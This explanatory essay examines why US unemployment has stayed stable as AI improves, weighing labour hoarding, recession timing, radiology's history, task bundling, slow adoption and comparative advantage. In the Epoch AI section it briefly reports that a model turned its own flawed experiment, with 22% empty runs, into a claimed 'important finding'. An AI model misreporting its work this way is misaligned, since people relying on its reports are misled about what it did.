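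Sticky wages are less of an obstacle than they first appear, because newly created jobs have no existing pay to cut. An employer can offer $17 for a new kind of job without cutting the wages of its current staff. Wages are stickiest where displaced workers try to enter occupations with settled pay scales.

Displaced workers may also lack the right skills or live in the wrong place. A laid-off programmer in San Francisco cannot immediately fill a nursing post in Ohio, however many there are. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* concedes that if AI automates a wide enough range of jobs, lawyers and software engineers may struggle to find other work that uses their talents. They would then accept lower pay or search for longer. Hosseini and a co-author expect the problem to fade as younger people train for work that AI does not do.

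Training for the right work requires knowing what that work will be. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI will change the value of human expertise, and that it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive. Their scenarios range from gradual automation to human labour becoming completely obsolete. In the milder scenarios, people face a hard move from one kind of expertise to another, and more time makes that move easier. If expertise itself loses its economic value, retraining will not help.

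A mismatch between displaced workers and shadow jobs is evidence against smooth absorption now, but it gives little reason to doubt that mass unemployment could occur. Workers who cannot move into shadow jobs are unemployed even while many of those jobs remain unfilled, so the number of undone tasks overstates the reserve of work available to them.

### Whether the reserve runs out

An obvious reply is that the reserve of shadow jobs will never run out, because people always think of more things to want. Economists call the belief in a fixed amount of work the "lump of labour fallacy". *Will we ever run out of new jobs* makes this reply by describing modern people as "technologically unemployed farmers".

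Nottingham, a blogger, roughly estimates that between 1900 and 2020 human labour grew about 2.5 times, while the total work done in the economy, including work by machines, grew about 16 times. By this estimate, people now do only 4% of all work. The share done by people can evidently fall very far without causing unemployment, so a forecast that AI will do most of the world's work does not by itself imply that anyone will be out of a job.

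The shadow-jobs argument can still hold despite this, because it depends only on the work that people can still do better or more cheaply than AI shrinking faster than new work of that kind appears. The total amount of work does not have to be fixed. In the timeline, unemployment stays flat as long as at least 3.5 points' worth of new shadow jobs appear each year, enough to replace those that displaced workers fill and those that AI takes over. In the United States, that would be about 6 million new jobs a year that AI cannot yet do.

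Readers of Nottingham's post raised this difficulty in the comments. One wrote that there must be enough important jobs that AI can't do to employ everyone, not just some, and thought this "a very strict requirement". Another gave an example of a new job that soon disappeared. Self-driving cars needed people to sit behind the wheel and watch the road, but Waymo's driverless taxis no longer carry them.

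Karnofsky thinks displaced workers could move into a wide range of other jobs. He argues that AI could leave 3 million American truck drivers permanently unemployed only if it outperformed them at essentially every economically valuable task, including physical and social ones. He thinks AI that can do the work of scientists and engineers might well arrive before that. If so, displaced workers could keep finding other jobs through most of the AI progress that people now worry about, and unemployment would be one of the last things to change.

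Shadow jobs are by definition worth less than the going wage, so AI has to be cheap as well as capable before anyone will use it for them. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* points out that the most advanced models may stay expensive to run, which would protect some human work for a while. But the cost of any given level of ability tends to fall over time. Once AI is cheap enough, an employer with a newly worthwhile task will give it to AI from the start instead of hiring a person.

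The reserve is finite because pay has a floor. Minimum wages, benefits, savings and family support set a level below which people cannot or will not work. Without a floor, wages could keep falling and employment could stay high at very low pay. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* predicts this outcome where benefits are small or absent. Comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth employing a less capable worker when the more capable one is more useful elsewhere, also tends to keep people employed.

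A generous basic income would raise the floor, so the reserve of shadow jobs would run out sooner, though people who chose to live on that income and stopped looking for work would not count as unemployed. In a reply to Leicht and Ball, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if AI outgrows human abilities, "the jobs will vanish, or they will be rather fully fake". A government could hold the unemployment rate down indefinitely by subsidising jobs with no real value.

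None of this shows whether the reserve would run out within a few years or many decades. The toy model in *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* produces both outcomes. In one scenario, AI does most of the work by 2040 and people still have full employment and rising wages. In another, AI displaces people rapidly while the total amount of work grows explosively by 2030.

### Whether evidence could refute the argument

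A theory that predicts stable unemployment before broad displacement is hard to disprove. Each month of stable unemployment fits it, and its supporters can explain another stable year by assuming a larger reserve of shadow jobs. Leicht and Ball see a similar problem in interpreting disruption, because the early disruption that would precede broad displacement would look much like the ordinary upheaval of an industrial revolution. They conclude that it will be some time before anyone knows which is happening.

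The argument is easier to test with a starting date, and it can't be refuted if its defenders can choose that date afterwards. If displacement at the timeline's pace had begun in November 2022, when unemployment was 3.6%, the rate would have been about 7.6% in November 2026. It was 4.0%, so that version is wrong. If displacement begins in December 2026, unemployment stays flat until the autumn of 2029, is about 6% at Amodei's deadline in May 2030, and passes 10% in mid-2031. His forecast would then have been postponed by about a year.

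The argument is easier to challenge on what it implies about the calm period. If it is right, large numbers of people should be leaving work that AI can do and taking other jobs. Pay in those jobs should be falling behind unless spending rises a great deal. Before the unemployment rate jumps, people should also start taking longer to find work as the better shadow jobs fill up.

Current hiring seems too low for shadow jobs to be absorbing workers on this scale. If 2% of the workforce were displaced each year, absorbing them would take about 280,000 extra hires a month, yet in October 2026 employers hired roughly 900,000 fewer people than they would have at the 2022 rate. Other factors have reduced hiring, such as fewer people quitting one job for another, and a smaller flow of displaced workers could be hidden within the total. Still, it would be surprising if millions of workers were moving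 into shadow jobs while hiring and firing are both low. Those low rates fit better with displacement that is still small, or with firms that are not yet dismissing the workers whom AI could replace.

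## The argument that firms delay job cuts until a recession

Many of the workers whom AI has made partly unnecessary may still be on the payroll. If so, they count as employed in the unemployment rate and have not had to move into other work. Employers would be most likely to dismiss many of them at once during a recession.

### Why firms keep workers they do not need

Economists call this labour hoarding. A firm keeps workers it does not currently need because dismissing and rehiring are costly. The idea goes back to Walter Oi's 1962 article "Labor as a Quasi-Fixed Factor". Oi pointed out that firms pay for recruitment and training as well as wages, and lose this investment when a worker leaves. He expected firms to keep skilled workers in a slump, because they had invested most in them, and to lay off unskilled workers first.

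In 1985 Jon Fay and James Medoff published a survey of American factory managers about their most recent downturn. The typical plant had paid for about 8% more hours of manual work than production required. Roughly half of those extra hours went to other useful work, such as maintenance, and the rest were hoarded. If American employers were hoarding 4% of their workers today, that would be about 6.5 million people, nearly as many as are unemployed.

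A firm keeps a worker as long as it expects to lose less by keeping her than it would spend on dismissing her and later hiring and training someone else. Suppose she earns $6,000 a month and AI has taken over part of her job, so her remaining work is worth $5,000. The firm loses $1,000 a month. If dismissal and rehiring would cost $15,000, the firm can afford to wait 15 months for her to become fully useful again. If a recession cuts the value of her work to $3,000, the firm loses $3,000 a month and can afford to wait only five months.

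A firm that expected to need a worker again in ten months would therefore keep her in normal times but dismiss her in a recession, even though AI was no better at her job than before. Recessions also make rehiring cheaper, because more people apply for each post, so a firm might dismiss her even if it expected to need her again sooner.

Hoarding makes less sense when AI replaces work than in an ordinary slump, because firms hoard workers they expect to need again. A factory with few orders expects more later, but a firm whose software now does a third of an accountant's work has little reason to think that work will come back. If the firm were certain it wouldn't, it would compare the permanent loss from keeping her with the cost of dismissal, and would usually dismiss her straight away. Firms are therefore likely to hoard workers whom AI could replace only while they are unsure whether the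 AI is reliable or whether rising sales will give those workers something else to do. They will eventually find out, whether or not there is a recession.

The wait also gets shorter as AI improves. If the value of the worker's output fell by a further $200 every month, the firm's total loss would pass $15,000 in the ninth month instead of the fifteenth.

Firms can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If 2% of staff quit each month, a firm that replaces none of them is almost 10% smaller after five months and more than a fifth smaller after a year. This would produce the present combination of weak hiring and few layoffs, and the people who lost out would be job applicants. It weakens the recession argument, because a surplus that firms can work off within a year will be gone before a recession that is three years away. The argument is stronger where few people quit, and people quit less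 when other employers are not hiring.

### Goldman Sachs's forecasts

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has made the most detailed case that firms will delay AI job cuts until a downturn. In October 2025 two of its economists, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, described "jobless growth", in which output rises but employment barely grows, as partly the new normal. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*, quotes their warning that AI's full consequences "might not become apparent until a recession hits". They reasoned that companies use recessions to restructure, especially after a productivity boom in which they may have hired too many people. They doubted, however, that technology could cause very high unemployment.

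A year later their colleague Joseph Briggs quantified the argument, estimating that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In June he had estimated the 9% at 15 million workers over a decade. Spread evenly, that would be 125,000 people a month, compared with about 1.6 million layoffs and discharges employers already make each month.

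Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. According to 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*, each 1% gain in productivity from new technology has in the past come with the loss of 0.5 to 0.6% of jobs and a drop of about 0.2 percentage point in hiring. At the higher rate of job loss, a 15% gain would come with the loss of 9% of jobs, and hiring would drop by about 3 percentage points.

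The effect on unemployment is smaller, because many displaced workers soon find other jobs or stop looking. Each 1% gain raised the unemployment rate by a peak of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and the effect faded after about two years. If the 15% gain were spread evenly over ten years, the unemployment rate would therefore be only about one percentage point higher than otherwise during the transition.

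Unemployment would rise much more if the job losses were bunched in a recession. Briggs found that the effect on unemployment was 0.1 to 0.2 point larger when the national rate was already rising. If half of the 15% gain arrived during one recession, it would add 3 to 4.5 points to unemployment. A recession that would otherwise raise the rate from 4% to 7% would raise it to between 10% and 11.5%, which is within the range Amodei forecast. This is an extreme case, and it extrapolates from a relationship that Briggs estimated from much smaller gains. But unemployment could reach 10% for a year or two even if AI displaced no more people than Goldman expects.

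In August 2025 Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong had put displacement at 6–7%, within a range of 3–14%. They used the same 15% productivity gain, so the later figure is higher because it assumes more job losses per point of productivity. At the time, Goldman Sachs quoted them as sceptical that AI would greatly reduce employment over the next decade. Briggs's wording has also become gloomier. On Goldman Sachs' podcast in June he spoke of workers being "reallocated to new positions", whereas in October he called them displaced. The two descriptions are compatible, since his 9% covers everyone who has to leave a job, including those who quickly find another.

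The 15% gain is the weakest part of the forecast. People who expect AI to do most office work would expect a far larger gain, but could not simply multiply it by 0.6, because that ratio comes from technologies that left people plenty of other work to do. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Briggs and Dong have also estimated that AI could automate 25% of all work hours. If it displaced only 9% of workers, most of the time it saved would stay inside existing jobs. People might use some of that time to do more or better work. The rest would be slack, which a firm short of money could cut.

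Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman's economists, in their November 2026 outlook for 2027, expect the low-hire, low-fire market to last one more year "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact". They expect the economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027 and do not forecast a recession. Stable unemployment in 2027 would therefore not be evidence against their view. A recession might not show whether they are right either, since unemployment rises in every recession.

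Slow adoption may explain more of the delay than hoarding does. According to 赵, Briggs notes that only 23% of American establishments use AI in any of their regular work. An employer that has not adopted AI cannot be hoarding workers whom AI has made unnecessary. Large firms adopt sooner, so the share of workers affected may be higher than 23%, but most of the job losses in Goldman's forecast would come from AI that firms have yet to install. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) put the effect so far at only about 16,000 fewer new jobs a month over the previous year and an extra 0.1 percentage point of unemployment.

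A shortage of workers may have softened AI's early effects. Two other Goldman analysts, Peng and Walker, found that the occupations most threatened by AI already had too few workers, so AI could fill gaps before it replaced anyone (Miami Herald, 2026). The *Herald* reports that this shortage has mostly ended, and Peng and Walker expect workers to have to adjust more in the next stage. If they are right, displacement could grow in the next few years even if the economy stays healthy.

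### What past recessions did to routine jobs

The main historical evidence for delayed job cuts comes from routine occupations, in which people such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators follow set procedures. Computers and industrial machinery have been taking over this work for decades. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) tracked American employment in these occupations through successive recessions and found that essentially all of the losses came in downturns. Around nine-tenths of the decline since the mid-1980s fell within a year of a recession.

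They also looked at why total employment recovered so slowly after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2008–09. When they recalculated those recoveries as if routine jobs had come back as they did after earlier recessions, total employment recovered promptly. The slow recoveries were therefore due to routine jobs that never returned.

Briggs found the same pattern over a longer period. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady while the economy was growing, but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterward.

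This is good evidence about timing, although it comes from a handful of recessions in one country. It is weaker evidence that firms held a hidden reserve of workers they did not need. Firms may have been automating steadily, with growing sales creating about as many routine jobs as machines removed. The losses would then have become visible when sales stopped growing, and employment would have followed the same steps without any firm keeping unneeded workers.

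These losses also did not lead to lasting mass unemployment. After the 2020 recession, unemployment was back to 3.6% by November 2022. People who expect AI to be different need a further reason, such as AI's ability to do both the old jobs and the new ones.

Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit especially hard, including photo processors, proofreaders, travel agents and bank tellers. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% over five years, and by almost 60% for photo processors. For every percentage point that national unemployment rose over the same period, employment in these occupations fell a further 4%. A severe recession that raised unemployment by five points would eliminate another fifth of their jobs. Briggs describes the results as close to an upper limit for AI, since the sample contains only occupations in which technology did the most damage.

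These occupations shrank more because workers left than because hiring fell. The share of workers leaving their jobs each year, whether they quit or were dismissed, rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 point. The present American labour market does not match this pattern, because employers are hiring little and dismissing few. If AI follows Briggs's historical pattern, displacement has barely begun and something else must explain most of the weak hiring. But if AI has weakened hiring, this transition is not following the pattern that Goldman's forecast relies on.

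Evidence from other countries gives less support to the idea that technology destroys jobs in recessions and keeps them from coming back. Other rich countries adopted much the same computers and industrial robots, so if these caused the slow American recoveries, employment should have recovered slowly there too. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, tested this using data on 28 industries and 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. According to IZA, the research institute that published their working paper, they compared recoveries after 1985 with earlier ones.

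Output recovered more slowly after the recent recessions than after earlier ones, but employment recovered no more slowly. Industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots did no worse than others. In a summary for LSE, Graetz and Michaels add that middle-skilled jobs had not recovered especially badly either, even in industries with a lot of routine work. They conclude that technology is unlikely to have caused jobless recoveries outside the United States, but the American ones remain a puzzle.

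Both studies can be right, because Graetz and Michaels tested how employment recovers, and American firms could still have delayed job cuts until recessions. But Graetz and Michaels's results make it hard to treat the American pattern as a general rule for how technology replaces workers. The difference may exist because American employers can dismiss workers more easily, while several European governments restrict dismissals and pay firms to shorten hours in a slump. If so, a wave of AI layoffs in the next recession is more likely in the United States than in Germany or France.

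### Managers who want to keep their staff

Managers may also keep people for reasons unrelated to the cost of rehiring. In a November 2026 essay, the political writer Richard Hanania listed eight reasons why a middle manager might keep employees after AI can produce their reports and spreadsheets. As Lichtenberg reports, the first was "To have people to boss around" and the last was to avoid feeling like a bad guy for cutting jobs. Others were to have someone to share the blame when things go wrong and loyal allies in office politics. Hanania thinks such motives put "real limits on how efficient the economy can be".

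These motives would affect hiring differently. A manager who feels guilty about dismissing people can still leave a post empty when someone resigns, so the surplus shrinks as people leave. A manager who wants subordinates or allies will replace people who leave. Low hiring alongside low firing therefore seems to fit guilt better than empire-building, although a weak economy could also produce it.

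Competition limits how long either motive can protect jobs. Take a firm with sales of $100 million and costs of $90 million, half of which is payroll. If a fifth of the payroll pays for work that AI could do for almost nothing, dismissing those workers would raise the firm's profit from $10 million to nearly $19 million. Its middle managers might prefer to keep them, but its owners would have a strong reason to overrule the managers. New competitors could also undercut the firm on price, because they would have no existing staff to feel guilty about dismissing.

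The same firm could keep its surplus staff for years while it was making $10 million a year. In a recession that wiped out the profit, it would have to find savings quickly. Managers who keep people out of kindness or vanity can therefore delay job cuts and then make them suddenly, just as firms that hoard labour do.

### Whether make-work can grow as fast as AI removes it

The delay could become permanent if organisations kept inventing new tasks for the people AI had freed. In January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Zvi Mowshowitz considered this possibility for make-work, meaning tasks that satisfy a rule or keep up appearances without producing anything useful. If much of the economy already consists of make-work, automating it may just lead to more.

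Mowshowitz (2023) argues in *Escape Velocity from Bullshit Jobs* that the hours spent on paperwork will fall if AI speeds up the work faster than the requirements grow. He imagines a tax authority that requires 100 pages of paperwork for each employee, which takes ten hours without AI and one hour with it. The authority might eventually demand 500 pages of more complicated paperwork, which would take ten hours even with AI. But Mowshowitz thinks this change would need at least a decade, and a fivefold increase over ten years is only about 17% a year.

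Make-work is more likely to survive AI where people compete against each other. Harvard admits the same number of students however good the applications are, so if AI improves everyone's application, applicants have to put more effort into other ways of standing out. Much the same could happen to lawyers on opposite sides of a case. Organisations can also demand things that AI cannot supply, such as attendance at meetings, and Mowshowitz expected make-work to shift increasingly to face-to-face tasks.

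Governments could protect some jobs by allowing only licensed professionals to use AI for certain work, which would keep those professionals necessary, at least legally. Mowshowitz expected such rules to partly work. Each professional would still get through more work, but the profession would shrink slowly at best, and people would often use AI to do the work themselves.

In 2023 he doubted that AI would speed up work fast enough to outrun make-work. AI has improved greatly since then, which by his reasoning strengthens the case that it will. He also allowed that make-work could survive. In one of his two models, resistance to make-work weakens as an economy gains slack, meaning spare resources. If AI made firms and governments much richer, they could pay for far more unnecessary work.

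Make-work jobs could last indefinitely where no competitor can undercut the employer, as in public agencies, monopolies and licensed professions. Elsewhere, they are unlikely to survive both competition and recessions. Make-work alone could prevent mass unemployment only if the sheltered employers kept hiring, because keeping their current staff until retirement would not help people looking for a first job.

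## The case that the forecasts were wrong

Stable unemployment may mean that AI does not cause mass unemployment. Similar forecasts have failed before. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), the economist Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Simon was wrong about the machines, so his mistake is weak evidence of what happens to jobs once such machines exist. A later forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, is a better test because much of the technology did arrive.

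### Radiologists since 2016

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has since won a Nobel Prize, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

A year later, the AI model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. The radiology products flag urgent scans, outline tumours and draft reports.

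Yet the number of radiologists kept growing. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The population was also ageing, which increased the demand for scans.

AI often did worse in hospitals than in tests. Most of the models are built to detect a single condition in one type of scan, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data was not used to train them. Even accurate advice does not always help doctors. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found in an experiment that showing AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average.

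Law and insurance also protected the radiologists. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and many malpractice policies cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed. A hospital that let software sign its reports might have to pay for any mistakes itself.

The other reason is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the interpretation and the other work took as long as before, each radiologist could handle 1.56 times as many scans (1 / 0.64). Hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans rose by 56%.

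Growth on that scale has happened before. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, which made reading a scan much faster. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, and Mousa reports that no radiologists were laid off.

The 36% figure may be out of date. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, claims that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", though AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. If Katz is right, regulation protects many of these jobs, and most office workers have no such protection.

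Radiology shows that AI can do well on expert tests for almost a decade without reducing employment. Whether that can last depends on which explanation matters most. Explanations that would still hold if AI could do nearly every task well and cheaply give a reason to think that mass unemployment will never come, while the others explain only a delay.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Employers hire people to do whole jobs, and AI may be able to do only some of the tasks in each. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation therefore depends on how costly it is to separate those tasks from the rest of the job.

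In a "weak bundle", different workers can easily do different tasks. An assistant who books travel and files expense claims could leave the claims to AI and keep booking travel. In a "strong bundle", one person has to do all the tasks. *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* gives the example of a trial lawyer. A lawyer who has not worked through the evidence will struggle to question a witness about it, so a firm gains less by handing the preparation to another person or AI.

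The economics blogger Noah Smith summarises the model's predictions in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*. Jobs with weak bundles survive at first because AI makes their output cheaper and customers buy more of it. They decline once further price cuts no longer increase sales by much. Jobs with strong bundles resist automation until AI becomes extremely capable.

Smith also cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that is consistent with this. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers had taken on new tasks such as checking AI's output. The study ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. However, the AI systems of 2024 were much weaker than today's and could rarely complete long tasks on their own.

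AI can also lead firms to split up tasks that one worker used to do together. Firms often give two tasks to one worker because passing work between people wastes time, which costs more when those people are highly paid experts. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) points out that if AI does one of the tasks and a person only checks the result, the job may need less skill and pay less. Time lost to hand-offs then costs the firm less, so it has less reason to keep the tasks together.

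A strong bundle may protect only the most expert person in a team. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a senior job can survive while the junior role that used to supply part of its work disappears. For example, a senior lawyer who drafts documents with AI might stay just as busy but stop hiring trainees.

Bundling protects the trial lawyer because some of the work still needs a person and is hard to separate from the rest. It would not protect most jobs from AI that could do nearly every task. Once AI can do all the work in a job, the firm can automate the whole job at once without separating its tasks. Strong bundling could therefore make job losses come later and more suddenly.

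### How current AI performs in real jobs

The research group Epoch AI measures how close AI is to doing the work of Epoch's staff. It gives models tasks the staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in October 2026. The two best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

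A score of 65% still counts as a failure because, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

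Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of the employee standard.

These results are compatible with AI's success in programming. The best models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but these tasks usually have a clear goal and a way to check whether the program works. Hong and colleagues found that AI did better on clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgement.

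Most tests of AI on office work also use clearly defined tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that even high scores would not imply that AI could do whole jobs. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, takes a similar view of the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

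Epoch's results help explain why capable AI has displaced few people so far, since someone still has to find and fix its mistakes. But they give little reason to expect displacement to stay low. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand more tasks to AI as it reaches the human standard on them. The test covers only a few kinds of work at one research group, so other jobs may be closer to automation or further from it.

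### Slow adoption

Even when AI is good enough for a job, employers may take years to use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue this in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations, habits and laws change slowly. Electricity also spread slowly, and factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and production around them.

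People have taken up chatbots much faster than this. According to Chicago Booth Review, generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. But using a chatbot is far easier than reorganising a business around AI. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) gives the example of hospitals, which cannot quickly change who is legally responsible for a patient's care. Slow adoption in radiology supports this argument. By one estimate that Mousa cites, only 48% of radiologists used AI at all eight years after Hinton's forecast.

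Slow adoption explains a delay in job displacement almost by definition. The delay might shrink as AI improves, because more capable AI could do much of the work of installing itself, and new firms could build their operations around it from the start. Laws are the main exception, since a government can require a human signature indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI. Those jobs could last if people decide to keep control, even where AI would do the work better alone.

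### Growing demand for cheaper products

Firms that need less labour for each product do not necessarily employ fewer people. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for each unit of a product by 30%, and competition forces the price down by 30% too. Let e be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. The price is now 0.7 times what it was, so sales are 0.7^(−e) times what they were. Employment is the labour per unit multiplied by the number of units, so it changes by the factor

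0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1−e)

Employment falls by about 16% if e is 0.5 and rises by about 20% if e is 1.5.

The price would usually fall by a smaller percentage than the labour per unit, because firms have other costs. If wages are half of all costs and the other costs stay the same, saving 30% of the labour lowers the price by only 15%. Employment then falls by about 11% even when e is 1.5. It would rise only if e were above about 2.2, so growing demand protects fewer jobs than the simple formula implies.

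The effect of lower prices on demand can also change over time. Albrecht summarises the economist James Bessen's research on how this happened in textiles, steel and cars. Power looms reduced the labour needed to make each yard of cloth, but cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it, and textile employment rose for decades. Eventually people had most of the cloth they wanted, and further automation cut jobs. Steel and cars followed the same pattern.

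Software may now be in the growth phase. AI has changed programming more than most work, yet Berger notes that software developers' share of American employment rose over the year to October 2026. That is evidence against the idea that AI destroys jobs as soon as it can do much of the work. But judging by Bessen's industries, the rise is a poor guide to employment ten years from now.

If AI did all the work of making a product, selling more of it would create no jobs. But customers might spend the money they saved on something that does need people. Albrecht argues that human work would disappear only if none of this money ever reached a person. In his example, AI does all the work in 85% of the economy and labour makes up 30% of the value of the rest, so workers still receive 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all spending.

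Albrecht offers this only as a lower limit, and it is very low. If workers receive about half of all income today, the economy would have to grow about elevenfold for their total pay to stay the same at that limit. His argument is a reason to think a complete end to human work is unlikely, but it is fully consistent with mass unemployment.

### New tasks for people

New technology has also created new kinds of work. In a 2018 paper, "The Race between Man and Machine", the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model the economy as a range of tasks ordered by complexity. Machines do the simpler tasks and people do the rest. Automation displaces workers as machines take over more complex tasks. New, still more complex tasks, in which people have the advantage, appear at the top of the range and replace old ones at the bottom. In the model, demand for labour holds up as long as new tasks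 appear about as fast as machines take over old ones.

In the model, changes in wages can keep automation and the creation of new tasks in balance. If automation gets ahead, wages fall relative to the cost of machines. Inventors then gain less from automating work and more from creating new tasks for people, so automation slows and new tasks appear faster.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith argues that so far people have gained new tasks faster than machines have taken over old ones. He gives "digital media marketing" and "dance therapist" as examples of jobs that did not exist in 1950. The median American's income also grew by about 50% after inflation between 1974 and 2022, when it should have fallen if people had been competing for a shrinking set of tasks.

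This explanation assumes that people are better than machines at new tasks when those tasks first appear, so it probably would not hold if AI could do nearly everything. AI that learns quickly enough could do new tasks from the first day. Even in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the economy ends up automating every task if machines are cheap enough relative to labour.

### Comparative advantage

The arguments so far assume that people remain better than AI at something. Smith's main argument is that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at every task, because computing power is scarce and its owners will save it for the most valuable work.

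In his example, a unit of computing power can provide a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide one worth $200. But the same computing power could do electrical engineering worth $2,000. If AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total, compared with $1,000 if AI sees the patient and the doctor has nothing to do.

The AI's appointment is worth $800 more than the doctor's, so she keeps the work as long as the computing power it would use is worth more than $800 elsewhere. As computing power becomes abundant, its owners will run out of their best uses for it, and the next use could be worth less than $800. Smith replies that abundant AI would make society much richer, and that richer people would demand even more from AI, which would keep computing power valuable. That may be right, but the price of computing power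 has fallen for decades even as people have found more uses for it.

The argument also requires that AI be limited by something people do not need themselves. Horses were once the best way to pull a cart, but they needed land and human care that became more valuable elsewhere, and their numbers collapsed once motor vehicles arrived. If energy is the limit, AI's owners could bid up its price until people could not live on their wages. Smith thinks governments would probably prevent this, and when he republished the post in 2026 he called for laws limiting the energy and land data centres can use.

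People would therefore keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AI did everything better, as long as computing power stayed scarce enough. But that doesn't guarantee wages above the lowest level people need or will accept.

### Work that people want other people to do

Customers may want a person to do some kinds of work even when AI could do it equally well. The economist Alex Imas expects "relational" services, in which the person is part of what the customer pays for, to become a larger part of the economy. These include teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craftwork.

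Imas's *What will be scarce?* starts with the history of farming. As food became cheaper, people spent a smaller share of their income on it and more on manufactured goods and services, and workers moved into those industries. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes, which changed what people wanted, account for over 75% of this shift and changes in relative prices for the rest. If AI makes goods cheap, real incomes will rise again, and he expects people to spend more of the gain on services from other people.

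The spending of rich households gives some support to this. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But restaurants and schools have never had a good alternative to human staff, so the spending may only show that rich people like better meals and better education, whoever provides them.

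An experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the preference for human work more directly. Participants bid on art prints, some of which they believed involved AI. Making a print exclusive raised the value of human-made art by 44% but raised the value of AI-generated art by only 21%. This suggests people see AI's work as easy to copy, which matters for art and luxury goods. The experiment is weak evidence that people would pay extra for a human nurse, and few people care whether a human does their bookkeeping.

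Albrecht discusses the economist Philip Trammell's objection that even if people value human services, AI may keep inventing new products that compete for the same money and time. Coca-Cola's share of the American soda market fell from half to below 20% as new drinks appeared, even though many people still liked the original. Human services could lose their share of spending in the same way. Albrecht replies that for this to happen, AI products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human service at once.

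A preference for human service is the least vulnerable of these explanations to better AI, because a machine cannot become a person by improving. It is unclear how many jobs this preference would support. Imas claims only that workers' share of total income would remain substantial, not that it would stay at its present level. He also limits the argument to rich countries, since poorer ones depend more on selling the standardised goods that AI would make cheap.

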